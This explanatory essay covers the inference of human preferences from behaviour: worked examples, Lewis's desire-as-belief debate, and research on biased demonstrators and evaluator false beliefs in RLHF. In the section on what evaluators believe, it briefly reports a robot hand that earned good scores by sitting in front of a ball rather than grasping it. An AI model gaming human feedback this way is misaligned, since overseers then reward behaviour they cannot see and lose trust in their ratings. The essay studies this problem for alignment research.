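Hamza compares the average number of bird deaths in each column, 6.5 and 5.5, and orders double glazing. He receives the transparent kind. An observer who assumes he chose among all four windows thinks he accepted nine bird deaths when he could have had two, and concludes that he hardly cares about birds.

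Aronowitz would say that Hamza is ambivalent, and that he could resolve this either by sorting windows differently or by caring less about birds. Caring less seems wrong for Hamza, who would surely thank anyone who mentioned the coating. It is more plausible for someone like Masha, whose way of sorting comes from something that once mattered to her. In either case, the observer needs to know how Hamza sorted the windows.

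### Wanting something to be true

What a person wants can also affect which facts they consider. According to Byrnes, a thought with negative valence tends to drop out of the mind and make room for another. This usually helps people decide, since someone who dislikes a plan stops thinking about it and turns to another. But the thought that a cherished plan might fail is also unpleasant, so people spend too little time on it.

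Suppose the law student asked six lawyers about their work before she enrolled, and three loved it and three hated it. The unhappy conversations were painful to think about, and she forgot two of them, so she remembers three happy lawyers out of four. Even if she weighs everything she remembers fairly, she will put her chance of enjoying the job at 75%, rather than the 50% she would estimate from all six conversations.

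The distortion affects the student's beliefs about both her own values and the law, so (d) and (f) both fail. As with the father who overestimated his daughter's talent, an observer can't infer the student's beliefs from the facts alone.

Byrnes derives this tendency from his model of the brain and doesn't report an experiment that measures it. He also says people can get around it by reframing the thought. Someone who can't bear to imagine her enemies winning the war may be happy to imagine them losing, and she can then plan at length with the problem framed that way. So wanting something doesn't always stop people from thinking about what could go wrong, and an observer can't correct for the tendency by subtracting a fixed amount of optimism from everyone's beliefs.

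### Lewis's theorem about desire as belief

If people learn about their values from evidence, valuing begins to look like a kind of believing. Lewis, whose principle of charity counted against inverted Alice, thought that he could prove a limit on this idea. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, he defended the view, associated with David Hume, that "we are moved entirely by desire" and that beliefs only guide us towards what we desire. His opponent holds that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If A is a proposition, A* is the proposition that A is good, and V measures desire on a scale from 0 to 1, this says

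V(A) = P(A*)

*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) gives a short version of the proof, which adds the assumption that learning A doesn't change how much a person desires A. Suppose she learns that A is true. Her desire for A should now equal P(A* | A), the probability that A is good given that A is true. By the added assumption, it should also equal her earlier desire, P(A*). So the two probabilities must be equal, which means that whether A is true can't be evidence about whether A is good. Even if A's truth and goodness are independent at first, new information can make them dependent.

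For example, let A be "the host serves her escamoles" and A* be "it is good that he serves them". She gives each a probability of 1/2 and considers them independent, so the four combinations have a probability of 1/4 each. Then she learns that the host is spiteful, knows her tastes better than she does, and won't serve them if that would be good. This rules out the combination where A and A* are both true and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. She now gives A* a probability of 1/3, so the strength of her desire for the dish should also be 1/3. When the host brings it in, the probability of A* falls to 0, and so should her desire. But by the added assumption, her desire should stay at 1/3.

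Bradley and List agree that one of the assumptions must be dropped, but they think Lewis chose the wrong one. If being served the dish is evidence that it is bad for her, she should want it less when it arrives. They also show that a person can keep both assumptions if her beliefs about plain facts are independent of her beliefs about what is good, and she learns only plain facts. The news about the host connects what he does with what is good, so it isn't a plain fact.

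According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), the added assumption also contradicts the decision theory Lewis was using, in which V measures how welcome a piece of news would be. If someone gives herself an even chance of surviving the day, the news that she will survive might be worth 1 to her, and the news that she won't, −1. Once she is 99% sure of surviving, the good news is worth only 0.02, and the bad news −1.98. Campbell also argues, in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, that the proof depends on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles.

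Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the thesis with the claim that a rational person desires something as much as she *expects* it to be good. Her expectation is the average of how good it might be, weighted by probability, as in expected utility. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* defends this version, but finds that it fits decision theory only if the content of a claim like "A is good to degree 5" can change as the person learns.

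In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) defend the original thesis in a similar way. Lewis's proof assumes that A* stays the same proposition while the person's beliefs change. If what counts as good depends partly on her state of mind, A* can change with her beliefs and keep the equation true. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy, because we would then have no reason to read A* as the claim that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply succeeds even if it is easy.

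These philosophers were not writing about reward signals, so applying their results to Wentworth and Lorell's account extends the debate. The account is closest to Broome's thesis, because the diner acts on an average over the values she might have. It is incompatible with Bradley and List's independence, because being told a plain fact, that escamoles are healthy, is supposed to affect how good she thinks they are. It can easily do without the added assumption, though, because the diner's estimates are meant to change with what she learns.

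The shifting content is harder to accept. Moving only the zero point does no harm, since the values of survival and death still differ by 2 for the woman who expects to survive the day. But if what counts as good for the diner shifted whenever her beliefs did, just enough to keep an equation true, her values would no longer be something fixed that she could learn about.

### A trial that looks like a preference

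People try things to find out whether they like them, which can mislead an observer who is inferring their preferences. Suppose the diner eats at the same restaurant once a week for ten weeks. Her usual dish is worth 6 to her. She has never had escamoles, and thinks there is a 30% chance that they are worth 10 to her and a 70% chance that they are worth 2. She will know which after eating them once.

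On average the escamoles are worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, which is less than the 6 she gets from her usual dish. But if she likes them, she can order them for the other nine weeks, and if she doesn't, she can go back to her usual dish. Trying them is worth 4.4 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 54 = 69.2 over the ten weeks, compared with 60 if she never does, so she orders them.

The observer starts with the same 30% and uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. He assumes that she knows what each dish is worth to her, so he calculates that she is about 55 times as likely to order escamoles if she prefers them as if she doesn't. After one meal, he is 96% sure that she prefers them. An observer who understood that she was experimenting would have stayed at 30%, because she would have ordered them either way.

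If she dislikes them and returns to her usual dish the next week, the first observer's odds fall by the same factor of 55, which takes him back to 30%. A week later he is almost certain she prefers her usual dish. He corrects this mistake as long as she can easily stop and he keeps watching. Such mistakes last much longer for choices people make once or twice in a lifetime. The law student was still finding out whether she wanted to be a lawyer, but her three years of hard work look like strong evidence that she did.

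Armstrong describes the same danger in machines that ask people what they want. In *cooperative* inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot work together to maximise the person's reward function, which she knows and the robot has to learn. In *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, he imagines a robot asking someone what she really wants. She says money, and says yes when the robot asks if she is sure. If the robot assumes that she knows her own reward function, it has no reason to ask anything else, and it tries to make as much money as possible.

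Armstrong would instead have the robot assume that she has several partial, simplified models of what she wants, which work well only in familiar situations. The robot would then ask about cases that separate money from the things she associates with it, such as whether she would want a fortune if she couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised her. He grants that the usual assumption is harmless in many circumstances, and that the robot might fail to combine her answers into anything coherent.

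A robot's choice of questions might also change her values, not just reveal them. If Byrnes is right that reflection can lead to different conclusions depending on how it proceeds, asking her about poverty and then loneliness might leave her with different values than asking in the opposite order.

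## How a wrong model of the agent's information distorts the result

The observer mistook the diner's first order of escamoles for a settled taste, but he soon corrected himself because her later orders reflected what she had learned she liked. But a person can also be wrong about the food itself. If nothing corrects her, each further meal makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion about her tastes.

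### Seven salads and three soups

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has either soup or salad for lunch every day. If she knew the facts, soup would be worth 2 to her and salad 1. But she wrongly believes that the soup harms her and subtracts 2 for the harm, so she acts as if soup were worth 0. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she picks salad with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.73. Over ten days she has salad seven times and soup three.

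Two observers watch these lunches. Each starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that soup is worth 2 to her and salad 1, or the reverse. The first assumes she is well informed. The second knows about her false belief and subtracts 2 from the value of soup under both hypotheses.

| | Chance of salad if she prefers soup | Chance of salad if she prefers salad |
|---|---|---|
| First observer | 0.2689 | 0.7311 |
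| Second observer | 0.7311 | 0.9526 |

For the first observer, each salad multiplies the odds that she prefers salad by 0.7311/0.2689, or e, and each soup divides them by e. Seven salads and three soups give odds of e⁴, about 55 to 1, so he is 98% sure she prefers salad.

The second observer calculates how likely the ten lunches are under each hypothesis:

- If she prefers soup: 0.7311⁷ × 0.2689³ ≈ 0.00217
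- If she prefers salad: 0.9526⁷ × 0.0474³ ≈ 0.000076

The first number is about 29 times the second, so he is 97% sure that she prefers soup. He is this sure because she had soup three times, and a woman who liked salad better and also thought the soup harmful would have it only once in about 21 lunches.

After ten more days with the same mix of lunches, the first observer's odds would rise to about 3,000 to 1 and the second's to about 800 to 1, still in favour of opposite conclusions. The observers can't tell from the lunches which of them is right, because a well-informed woman who preferred salad would also choose it with probability 0.73. An observer who thought it equally likely that she did or didn't have the false belief would finish at 50%, where he started.

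Knowing that she has a false belief isn't enough either. If the second observer thought she subtracted only 1 for the harm, he would be just 58% sure she preferred soup.

A canteen manager who acted on the first observer's mistaken conclusion might take soup off the menu, when the woman would have been better off with a note explaining that the soup was harmless.

### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

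One response is to infer the person's beliefs along with her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for simulated people walking to lunch. These agents follow the Boltzmann formula but maximise expected utility according to their own beliefs, which may be false and which they update by Bayes' rule.

The agents may also discount the future hyperbolically, multiplying a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures their impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so an agent would rather have $100 now. Thirty days ahead of the same choice, the $100 is worth about $3.20 and the $110 about $3.40, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, but when the day comes it prefers the $100. An agent that foresees this change is called sophisticated, and one that doesn't is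 called naive.

The walkers move around a small grid with a vegetarian café, two branches of a donut shop and a noodle shop. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. To illustrate temptation with invented numbers, suppose a donut is worth 6 at first and −4 afterwards, a café meal is worth 2 and then 6, and k is 1. The walker has to pass a donut shop two steps before the café.

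| | Donut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps before the donut shop | 6/5 − 4/6 ≈ 0.5 | 2/7 + 6/8 ≈ 1.0 |
| At the door of the donut shop | 6 − 4/2 = 4 | 2/3 + 6/4 ≈ 2.2 |

A naive walker sets out for the café but ends up eating a donut, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

An observer who assumes consistent planning can't easily explain the naive walk. If the walker wanted the café, she should have kept going, and if she wanted a donut, the other branch was nearer. He has to attribute the walk to noise or suppose that she prefers the branch she chose to the nearer one.

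Evans and colleagues' program infers the walker's utilities, her beliefs, her type of discounting, k and the amount of noise together. It calculates how likely each combination makes the observed walk, then applies Bayes' rule. From the naive walk, it infers either a lot of noise or a naive walker who values the café more than the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut.

The detour also leads past the noodle shop. If that shop was closed, the walker may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café. The program doesn't choose between the two explanations, but it links her preferences to her beliefs about the shop. The walk suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed.

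In a third case, the same walker eats at the donut shop twice and reaches the café once, by the detour. The program assigns a 59% probability to her preferring the café. If the model leaves out time inconsistency, it infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues then compared the program with people. They told 120 participants that the walker was fully informed and showed them two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. These participants rated explanations about yielding to or avoiding temptation highest. Another 71 participants, without this background, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

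The comparison for the three walks is less convincing. Of 50 participants, 27 (54%) thought the walker preferred the café, which Evans and colleagues present as similar to the program's 59%. But random guessing would produce about the same split. The result still suggests that many people don't just count visits, since counting would favour the donut shop.

This method works only for errors that the designer thought of. The program could represent false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting because someone had written both into it. It could not have represented, for example, a walker who avoided the café because she was mistaken about her own allergies, unless someone had added that possibility too.

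### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have the observer learn from data how people turn wants into actions, whatever errors they make, instead of relying on a list of biases. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. An observer who assumes that she discounts hyperbolically might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, when in fact she underestimated the work.

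The planner was a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Shah explained in an interview with Filan (2020) that such a planner can turn the true picture of the world into a false one and then plan with the false one. A planner learned from the woman at the canteen would have to include her subtraction of 2 for soup.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and that the planner is fairly simple. This still allows someone who always does the opposite of what she wants, so they added one of two further assumptions:

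- **The person is close to optimal.** They first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents. They then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together until they fitted the observed behaviour.
- **The observer knows what the person wants in some tasks.** They trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, froze it, and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.

Filan pointed out that economists can create known rewards in practice by paying people in lottery tickets. For someone who would rather have a ticket than nothing, two tickets add exactly twice as much expected utility as one, because they double the chance of winning.

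The experiment used 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The twelve simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each of these six. To score an inferred reward function, Shah and colleagues computed the optimal plan for it and measured the true reward that plan earned. The table gives this as a percentage of the maximum possible true reward.

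| Method | Average of all twelve | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator | Naive discounter with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Learn the planner, starting from optimality | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
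| Exact planner in place of the network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

Learning the planner improved results by about seven to ten points over assuming Boltzmann choice. Shah told Filan that he had expected knowing some rewards to help much more than it did. Without either extra assumption, the inferred rewards were almost worthless.

Yet that last method predicted behaviour best when Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards in place. It predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 62.0% and 63.6% for the two successful learners. The exact planner predicted only 25.7%, although its inferred rewards earned 98.1%. Several moves are often equally good, so low accuracy isn't always a sign of error. Still, anyone choosing among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with the worst rewards.

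Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner. That is true for the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner led by about ten points. But its average over all twelve demonstrators was well below that of either successful learner, because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten everything else in the table, but Shah and colleagues didn't include one.

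Assuming optimality did little damage when the demonstrators were biased but not noisy. The inferred rewards earned between 82.8% and 88.0%, about as much as those inferred from the optimal demonstrator. Shah and colleagues suggest that as long as a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, the observer learns where it is, which is nearly all he needs to know. The woman at the canteen is a harder case because her bias keeps her away from the option she would like best.

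Shah and colleagues worked only with simulated people in simple mazes. Shah later told Filan that he was not at all convinced the method would matter for aligning very capable AI. He expected a helpful assistant to learn mostly in other ways, such as reading, surveying the people affected and checking its plans with them.

Other researchers continued to specify the errors by hand. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed that a bias can even help an observer who models it correctly. In one of their examples, an agent chooses a direction near a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about them from its move. An optimistic agent risks heading for the larger reward, so the observer can infer where that reward is.

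Researchers have also tried to jointly infer an agent's rewards and its false beliefs about how the world works. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method by Gong and Zhang (2020) and work by Marklund and Van Roy (2024) on separating goals from beliefs.

### Which errors do harm

No behavioural model of a person will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person may depart from each of the standard models before the inference fails.

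In a companion paper, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) treat the environment's dynamics (the probability that each action leads to each outcome) as part of the behavioural model. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the model also includes β and the rate at which she discounts the future.

Let g be the way the person really gets from a reward function to a policy, and f the way the observer assumes. If her reward function is R, he sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ that satisfies

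f(R′) = g(R)

If f and g are the same, R′ may still differ from R, but only in ways that her behaviour could never reveal. If they differ, R′ may be wrong in other ways too. The error does no practical harm if the same actions are best under both R′ and R.

An error in β alone is usually harmless in this sense, because it only multiplies all the inferred differences in value by the same number.

Errors about the dynamics are more dangerous, and even a small one can matter when the stakes are high. The commuter and the woman at the canteen are both examples, because each acts on false beliefs about what her choices lead to, while the observer's model uses the true facts.

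Suppose a diner would value mussels at 3 and pasta at 1, but thinks that mussels carry a 2% risk of a severe reaction, which would cost her 200. Mussels are then worth 3 − 0.02 × 200 = −1 to her, so she values them 2 less than pasta. The true risk is 0.1%. An observer who knows the value of pasta and the cost of a reaction, but assumes that she knows the true risk, solves

x − 0.001 × 200 = −1

and gets x = −0.8. He concludes that she dislikes the taste of mussels. He was wrong about her estimate of the risk by only 1.9 percentage points, but this changed the inferred value by 0.019 × 200 = 3.8. If the reaction were a mild rash that cost her 5, the same mistake would have changed it by less than 0.1.

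So an observer can't judge his model by how many of a person's beliefs it gets right. Errors about hundreds of beliefs may do no harm if those beliefs hardly affect her choices, while an error about one small probability may lead him to infer the reverse of her preferences.

Skalse and Abate also describe earlier work on particular errors. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that a wrong assumption about which options a person was choosing among is catastrophic in some cases. The observer made this mistake about Hamza's windows. Viano and colleagues studied wrong dynamics in 2021 and proposed an algorithm to handle them better. Chan, Critch and Dragan's experiments confirmed that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but they also showed that improving the models reduces those errors.

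### When the right model of discounting is not enough

Most work on IRL assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, with γ at most 1. This is the only kind of discounting under which a person never changes her plans just because time has passed. In a companion paper, Skalse and Abate examine what an observer can infer about people who discount in other ways.

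In their example, a person can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. She can also go home instead of buying or instead of exercising. Buying is worth −1, exercising −16, the benefits 30 and going home 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so it looks better than going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. If she is naive, she will tend to buy the membership and not use it.

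An observer who assumes exponential discounting will think she never meant to exercise. Buying the membership and going home costs her 1 and gains her nothing, so he has to infer that she likes buying memberships.

An observer who knows exactly how she discounts may not do any better. The table compares her true rewards with an alternative made up for illustration.

| | True rewards | Alternative |
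|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, seen from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, seen from the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise (13) | Buy and go home (1) |

If she is naive and follows the Boltzmann formula, both sets of rewards give exactly the same probabilities of buying the membership and of exercising afterwards. A friend who got her to exercise would be helping her if the first set were correct, but if the second were, he would be making her do something she dislikes for no benefit.

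Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. When an agent discounts non-exponentially, IRL generally can't infer enough about her rewards to identify the correct optimal policy. The usual Boltzmann-rational agent doesn't pose this problem, because her most frequent action in any situation is also the best one for her. But the gym member most often goes home, which isn't best for her if we judge by the undiscounted total.

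Skalse and Abate point out that, because her preferences change as the exercise gets closer, nobody can say without qualification which policy is better for her. The observer therefore has to choose a standard, either her preferences at the reception desk or her preferences in the changing room.

Other situations could still distinguish between the two sets of rewards. For example, he could offer her a membership card for a gym that has closed down, which she would probably buy only if she liked having the card.

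### What evaluators believe an AI has done

Developers of AI systems face the canteen problem when they train on human feedback, because the evaluators whose preferences they infer may have false beliefs about the AI's behaviour. In an early experiment, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave good scores because they thought the hand was holding the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. The training procedure treated those scores as ratings of what the hand had really done.

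*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting each score as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If she approved because she thought the hand had grasped the ball, her approval shows that she values grasping, and the developer can reward grasping.

Their *human belief model* has four parts:

- a list of features that matter to the evaluator, such as whether a piece of code is valid;
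- an *ontology*, which specifies how strongly each feature is really present in each possible behaviour;
- a *feature belief function*, which specifies how strongly she believes each feature to be present, given what she saw;
- any restrictions on her values that the developer knows in advance.

The evaluator attaches a fixed weight R(ω) to each feature ω. If λ(ω) is the true strength of the feature and ε(ω) is the strength she believes it has, then

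true value of the behaviour = Σ λ(ω) · R(ω)

her score = Σ ε(ω) · R(ω)

where both sums run over all the features. The developer knows everything except the weights. He works them out from her scores and then uses them with the true strengths.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a child who scores four stories. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

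| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 give two equations, n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so the weight is 2 for non-linear storytelling (n) and −1 for moral lessons (m). Story 1 then gives a weight of −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict how much the child would like any other story whose features the developer knows.

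Their second example is about code. The features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, and the evaluator doesn't notice the only vulnerability in the samples. With invented weights of −10, −2, 1 and 3 for these features, in that order, she would give the sample with the vulnerability a score of 3, because she sees only that it is valid.

A developer who assumes that she saw everything attributes this score of 3 to validity and a vulnerability combined. He learns from the other samples that validity alone is worth 3, so he concludes that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities at all. A developer with the correct belief model knows that she missed the vulnerability. He can work out the other three weights, and he knows that he can't infer her weight on vulnerabilities from her scores.

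He still can't determine the weight for vulnerabilities, because +1 fits her scores as well as −10 does. Lang and Forré suggest adding a sample in which she does notice a vulnerability. In the invented case she would score it −10 + 3 = −7, which lets him work out the weight. The developer who assumes that she always sees everything now has scores of 3 and −7 for two samples that he considers identical. If he fits the weights by least squares, he gets −5 for vulnerabilities, half the true weight.

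The developer's prior knowledge may allow changes to the weights that would leave all of the evaluator's scores the same. The main theorem in this part of the paper shows that, in general, the effects of those changes on the true value of behaviour are exactly what he can't determine. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if there are no such effects.

Completeness is guaranteed if the developer can build the true feature strengths of every possible behaviour by adding and subtracting multiples of the strengths she believed she saw. In the code example, he can't do this until she notices a vulnerability somewhere, because until then the feature doesn't appear in anything she believes. Prior knowledge can also fill a gap. If the developer already knew that the child's weight for scariness was the opposite of her weight for moral lessons, he wouldn't need story 3.

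Completeness can hold even if the evaluator misreads many samples, as long as the developer knows how she misreads them and her beliefs vary enough between samples.

Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs this precisely, so Lang and Forré weaken the requirement. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the other can. They prove that if a developer's model covers the evaluator's true one and is complete, any weights in his model that reproduce her scores also give the correct value of every behaviour. He can use different features, provided that hers can be calculated from his by a linear formula that also matches her beliefs. However, a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true one, so he may need more varied feedback.

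Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to build covering models from large AI models, whose internal representations may include the evaluator's concepts. They present this as motivation for experiments, not as a tested method. Their main theory also assumes that values are a weighted sum of features and that the evaluator can give exact numerical scores, though an appendix considers pairwise choices.

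Coverage is a structural assumption that the developer can't fully check using the evaluator's scores. A model with a single feature called "goodness" can always reproduce the true values and the scores, but the developer could only write it down if he already knew how good every behaviour is. So he needs independent knowledge of what the evaluator notices.

### What evaluators believe an AI can do

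An evaluator can see exactly what an AI did and still hold false beliefs about what it will do next. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. But if the evaluator prefers that road because she overestimates how well the car drives, training may produce a car that takes it and falls off the cliff.

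The model of the evaluator's choices is again the Boltzmann formula, but the value of each clip depends on how she imagines the AI would behave afterwards. Suppose an AI can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one that leads to a fork with one branch worth 10 and the other −10. An evaluator who thinks the AI will always choose the right branch values the risky action at 10. If it chooses the wrong branch 60% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 on average, so training on her preference makes the AI choose the worse action.

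Dandekar and colleagues measure the human's error by δ, the difference between the value she assigns to an action and the value she would assign with ideal beliefs. The ideal beliefs are those that lead to the best AI the training can produce, which may be far from perfect. They prove that an error of δ lowers the trained AI's expected total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 lowers it by at most 10. The proof assumes that the human compares single steps without noise and that the AI follows every preference exactly.

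A test of this idea used a small grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The AI sometimes moved at random, and a simulated evaluator had her own belief about how often it did. The table shows the average reward after training.

| Evaluator's belief about random moves | AI makes none | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
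| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the 10% column, believing that the AI never moved at random gave a better result. The table also suggests that underestimating a good AI can be worse than overestimating a bad one. Believing that a perfect AI moved at random 30% of the time made the result more than 6 points worse, while believing that an AI with 30% random moves was perfect made it less than half a point worse.

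Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether real people's beliefs about an AI affect their preferences. Before judging a simulated self-driving car, one group watched a video of it driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error.

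Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The final analysis used 46 in each group and counted only the answers they were extremely confident about. Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the probability that the one who had seen the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other was. The control group didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

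This is good evidence that what people have seen an AI do affects how they judge its later behaviour, but weaker evidence that a change in beliefs was responsible. The participants' written comments on the car's abilities were more negative after the crash video, so their beliefs probably changed. But a crash can also make people care more about safety, so the video may have affected their preferences directly as well as through their beliefs.

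Dandekar and colleagues advise telling evaluators about an AI's known limitations and continuing to show them its latest behaviour during training. If the videos change only people's beliefs, this corrects a mistake. If the videos also change how much people value safety, it alters the preferences that the developer wants to measure. An experiment could help tell these cases apart by asking participants to judge a different car, driven by a person, after watching the first one crash.

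## Using the assumptions people make about one another

In ordinary life, people separate one another's beliefs from their wants all the time, though an experimenter may need a second car to find out which of the two a crash video changed in its viewers. A friend of the woman at the canteen might say, "She only avoids the soup because she thinks it's bad for her." That remark serves much the same purpose as the second observer's probabilities. The friend could be mistaken, but anyone else who knew what the woman believed about soup would probably explain her lunches the same way.

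*Figuring out what Alice wants* bases a proposal on the many assumptions people use to interpret each other, which differ little from one person to the next. Most of us agree, for example, that a particular person is angry, or that drink makes people less rational. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He thinks researchers could extract the missing assumptions from people, rather than derive them from first principles, and give them to the machine that infers preferences.

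A commenter asked why learning these assumptions would be easier than learning someone's values directly. Armstrong answered that the assumptions can be reused. An observer who has learned how people in general act on what they want can also infer what the commuter's neighbour wants, which isn't possible from knowing only what the commuter wants.

### What people agree is a mistake

*Three anchorings* compares three cases in which a buyer will pay more for one box of chocolates than for another.

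| What differs | Higher price | Lower price | How Armstrong expects people to judge the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number the buyer has just considered | High number | Low number | Almost everyone calls it a bias |
| The seller's manners | Ordinary | Very rude | People disagree |
| The taste | Delicious | Disgusting | Almost everyone calls it a preference |

In each case one detail changes and the price changes with it, so we can't tell from the prices alone which difference is an error. But hardly anyone would argue that people value paying a price close to a number they have just heard. The case of the rude seller is harder to judge, because his manners don't affect the chocolate but a buyer might reasonably refuse to reward rudeness.

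Armstrong predicted these judgements without running a survey. His predictions about the number and the taste seem likely to be right. If he is also right about the rude seller, people would sometimes have no shared assumption for a machine to learn.

### Three places to find the assumptions

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, published five months before the post about non-human Alice, describes the assumptions that could be extracted. People seldom hold a complete model of someone else. Instead they have passing thoughts, which Armstrong calls model fragments, such as "he's being silly" or "you won't get a promotion with that attitude". Some fragments are about wants ("I want chocolate now") and some are about rationality ("I'm irrational around them"). In others, a person judges an event from someone else's point of view, such as thinking that a man would be in a good position if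 a woman signed a cheque. The fragments can contradict one another, a problem Armstrong leaves for later.

He suggests three ways to get at them:

- **Direct access:** read the mental model itself.
- **Regret and surprise:** look for signs that events didn't match what the person's model led her to expect.
- **Trusted statements:** treat what people say in certain conditions as roughly true of their mental models.

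Only direct access requires looking inside the person. It can assign different preferences to two people who behave identically, because their brains may contain different models. Once the observer has decided which behaviour counts as regret and which conditions make people truthful, the other two methods must assign those two people the same preferences. Inverted Alice groans when the money-seeker would groan and confesses what the money-seeker would confess, so both methods would classify her as a money-seeker.

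Regret can help us choose between the two explanations of the commuter's behaviour. Suppose she learns that the tunnel has been open for weeks and exclaims that she could have been home early every night. This fits the natural explanation. Under the greedy explanation, she got what she wanted each evening and has nothing to regret. But the exclamation is also part of her policy, so a defender of the greedy explanation could say that she likes exclaiming. The exclamation is evidence against the greedy explanation only if we assume that such outbursts express regret.

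Armstrong compares regret to temporal-difference learning, which is how the child at the ice-cream stall corrected her estimate. But an outcome can fall short of what someone expected through bad luck as well as through a bad decision. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one in ten million chance of winning $5 million, so it is worth 50 cents on average. A man who always plays the same numbers skips a week, and they come up. He may regret it for the rest of his life, but an observer who took his regret as proof of an error would wrongly conclude that he should have bought the ticket.

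Deciding which statements to trust depends even more on the observer's assumptions. Armstrong contrasts a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer with a worker in an insecure job speaking on stage in front of his whole office. As an invented example, suppose a worker who likes his job would say so with probability 0.95 in either setting. If he dislikes it, he would still claim to like it with probability 0.90 on stage, but only 0.10 at the computer. An observer who starts at even odds and hears the worker say "I love it here" will be 51% sure that the worker likes his job if he said it on stage, and 90% sure if he said it to the computer.

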